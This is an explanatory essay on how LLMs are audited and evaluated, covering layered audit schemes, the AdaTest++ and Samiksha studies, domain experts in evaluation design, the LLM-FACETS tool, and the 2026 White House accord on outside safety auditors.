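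Only the model layer of an audit requires machine-learning skills. But the results of each layer inform the others, so an application auditor has to rely on a model audit that she may be unable to judge. For truthfulness, Mökander and colleagues suggest TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions from 38 fields, but warn that a model can do well on it and still be untruthful in a specialised field. An auditor who doesn't know this could read "90% truthful" in the model report and worry too little about the model's answers on employment law.

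The scheme was proposed without being tested. It also suits products built on a model better than people's own use of a general chatbot. If a recruiter opens a general chatbot in a browser, an application auditor has no recruitment product to examine. The scheme also excludes governance audits of the many firms that build on a model, because these would be hard to carry out.

### Hunting for failures with a model's help

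An auditor who has no formula has to look for failures, and the tool AdaTest is meant to make that easier. An LLM proposes test inputs for another model, and a person marks each result as a pass or a failure and sorts the tests into topics. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended it into AdaTest++, which lets users ask for tests in plain English, see all their topics as a tree, and mark a result "not sure". The researchers also watched six specialists in algorithmic harm at work and turned the specialists' strategies into fill-in-the-blank requests, such as "Write a test that is [style] and refers to [subject]".

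Six employees of a large technology company then used the tool for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in a commercial classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. On average they found a failure about every 72 seconds, and together they covered 26 topics. The classifier labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence with "poor" as negative. The bot wrote that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. The employees also found kinds of classifier failure that earlier research had rarely reported, in sentences about Catholicism, abortion and gun control.

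The study compares a conventional classifier with an LLM. People testing the classifier marked 3% of their saved tests "not sure", compared with 13% for people testing the LLM. With three people in each group, this difference is only suggestive. It is expected, though, because a label for a short sentence is usually right or wrong, while a statement such as "The most popular vacation spot with skiing is the Alps" is harder to mark.

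The study is weaker evidence about auditors without machine-learning training, because five of the six participants had professional experience of machine learning. Among those testing the bot, the more experienced found more failures. The study also had no comparison group without the new features, and the models it used are long obsolete.

The participants' mistakes are probably still typical. Two of them were looking for failures in simple arithmetic and didn't save the sums that the bot got right. If someone tries 40 sums, of which the bot gets 10 wrong, and saves those 10 but only 5 of the correct ones, the failure rate is 67% in the saved record but was 25% in the test. Another participant, looking for bias against Mormons, asked only for sentences that showed such bias, and had no neutral sentences about Mormons to compare them with. One person tested arithmetic because a child's maths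 textbook was lying nearby, which is a good way to get an idea for a test but not a way to draw a sample.

### Specialists in a development team

Annalisa Szymanski, who also led the study of dietitians and psychologists, spent 12 weeks in 2025 inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The university's teaching consultants served as the experts. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the project.

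The developers had drafted grading criteria for an LLM judge from online guides to good practice, and found them too generic. They invited six consultants to improve them, in three workshops of two. The consultants made the criteria more descriptive and noticed where the judge's scores differed from their own. But several struggled with the task and kept slipping into assessing the chatbot instead of the criteria the judge would use to grade it. One said it took her a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". Most of the changes were small, since nobody could change a criterion and immediately see new scores.

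The team then asked the consultants to rate the chatbot's answers, which meant reading each conversation in full, deciding which criteria applied, giving a score and justifying it. This was so tedious that the developers took over. They believed the workshops had taught them how the consultants would judge, but the study doesn't report a check of this.

The developers also questioned whether a criterion was useful if most answers scored perfectly on it, because it didn't help them compare models. Dropping such a criterion can hide rare failures, as can dropping benchmark tasks that most agents solve. Even if every answer so far had respected lecturers' confidentiality, the consultants would surely want to know about the first one that didn't.

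The study covered one team at one university, and the researcher took part in the team's work. Nobody measured how much the consultants improved the chatbot, though one developer guessed that their help would raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine. The study does show how specialists can drop out of an evaluation even when everyone wants them there. Sending the consultants the criteria in advance, letting them test edits live, and giving them fewer conversations to read might have kept them involved. The consultants suggested the first two changes.

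### Health questions from people who might ask them

Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India, gave non-specialists a larger part. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe how it worked:

1. The researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations that work in healthcare, and drew up eight topics and a set of grading criteria from what they said.
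2. Fifteen paid workers, native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, wrote 810 questions that they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.
3. Three LLMs answered every question.
4. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded their reasons as voice notes.
5. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers.

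The questions people ask are the best reason to involve such specialists. One person asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, as a friend had told her. Another had dengue fever and wanted to know whether papaya leaves would help. In an example from the interviews, a woman whose gynaecologist told her mother everything wanted to change doctors without making it awkward. A medical exam is unlikely to include that question, and a good answer requires tact and local knowledge as much as medical knowledge.

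The workers' sample of questions was not systematic either. An example about snakebite prompted several questions about rat bites. The questions tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The researchers had another 780 questions adapted from a real chatbot's records, but left them out of the ratings because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

The ratings are harder to interpret because the two LLM judges gave nearly everything high marks, while the workers' marks varied much more. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers' scores, so a judge's score accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the workers' scores. Hamna and colleagues conclude that the workers noticed omissions and subtle factual errors that the judges missed.

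That may be right, but the study can't establish it. It had no reference answers or doctors' verdicts, so nobody knows which answers contained errors. Varied marks can come from careful reading or from raters who disagree. The workers also reported that accuracy was hard to judge, even though the instructions asked only for a general impression. They felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. The researchers recommend that experts use a separate set of criteria to judge accuracy and safety. That division of labour seems right, because the workers know whether a Malayalam answer sounds natural and whether a poor family could follow the advice, but can't be expected to know whether the dose is correct.

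### How many errors do people miss?

None of these studies measured how often people accept a false answer because it reads well. The AdaTest++ study counted the failures that participants found, but not those they wrongly accepted. In the trial in which people used LLMs to identify medical conditions, about half of the lost accuracy arose between the model's output and the person's decision. But some of those people may have rejected a correct suggestion, so this figure doesn't measure over-trust. Experts can have this problem too, as the US physicians who compared medical answers tended to rate longer ones as more accurate.

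An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose the lender mixes 40 letters containing false reasons into 360 ordinary ones and gives all 400 to its compliance officer. She catches 26 of the 40, so her estimated miss rate is 35%, give or take about 15 percentage points. If she also finds 13 real errors among the ordinary letters, the best estimate of the total number of real errors is 13 / 0.65, or 20. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. They may well be easier, because a person who invents a false reason doesn't usually make it as plausible as an LLM does. The lender should also check how many correct letters she flagged, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 40.

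A reviewer can evaluate each letter much more reliably if she has the decision record to check it against. Without the record, she can judge only whether the reasons sound plausible, and LLMs are very good at producing plausible reasons.

### Tools that need no programming

Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-FACETS* that most evaluation software requires programming and a working technical set-up, which excludes many of the people legally responsible for oversight. Many tools also send the texts being evaluated to outside companies. Under EU data-protection law, a hospital that sent patient records this way would need a formal agreement with the recipient.

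LLM-FACETS, published in May 2026, runs in a web browser once an organisation has installed it on its own server. A compliance officer can upload a spreadsheet of questions and answers, choose measures and export a report. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE are computed on the server, so the text is not sent elsewhere. LLM judges receive the text, but the software can first replace names and other personal details with placeholders. Users can compare several judges and see each word of an answer coloured by the probability that the model gave it.

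This removes real barriers, but specialists still have to interpret the results. The faithfulness score, for example, is the share of claims in an answer that the supplied documents support. In a worked example, the paper says a score of 0.6 means that three of five claims are unsupported, but by its own definition three are supported and two are not. Since the score's designers made this mistake, a compliance officer could make it too.

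The colours are an unreliable guide to errors, although the paper suggests that they let auditors see when a model is guessing. When a model could equally well write "unable to" or "cannot", it will give each a middling probability. It can also give a high probability to a false date that appears often in its training data, and a reviewer who checks only the orange words would miss that error.

The designers tested the software's arithmetic thoroughly by comparing its word-overlap scores with those of standard programs. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the software with domain experts or compliance officers. Their accounts of a pharmacologist and a compliance officer using it are illustrations, so there is no evidence yet that such people reach better conclusions with it.

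### Who may audit the AI companies?

Demand for auditors is rising faster than agreement on what they should do. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside checks on their safety controls. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) On December 3, each company agreed to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31 to "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027.

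That left four weeks to hire an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and even the most limited takes weeks to a few months. A board committee that meets on time in January may therefore review its company's compliance before the auditor has reported anything.

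Avani Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai has a direct commercial interest in these rules because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Stricter entry rules, especially accreditation, would favour firms like hers over small research organisations such as METR.

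Desai's main point still holds up. New York's rule supplies the formula, so an auditor's competence hardly affects the result. An instruction to "monitor model safety" supplies no formula, so the auditor has to decide what to test, how hard to look and what counts as a failure. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. Mökander and colleagues, who had no product to sell, had already reached much the same conclusion in 2023 and expected different organisations to audit different layers.

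They also saw a risk of collusion when a company chooses and pays its own private auditor, because even a qualified auditor then depends on staying on good terms with the company. A government agency would be more independent and more uniform, but it could be slow, and other countries might not accept its verdicts. An industry body, a non-profit organisation or an international agency could do the audits instead, and each has a precedent in another field, such as workplace safety or nuclear medicine.

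Publication is also in dispute. Desai wants every report to state its scope, limits and important findings. Outside evaluators have asked for full editorial control, while Anthropic and OpenAI have sought a say over what evaluators publish. None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists requires a company to release what its auditor finds. If the companies follow the usual practice for governance audits, the full report will go to their managers, and a lender choosing a model will learn only that an audit took place.
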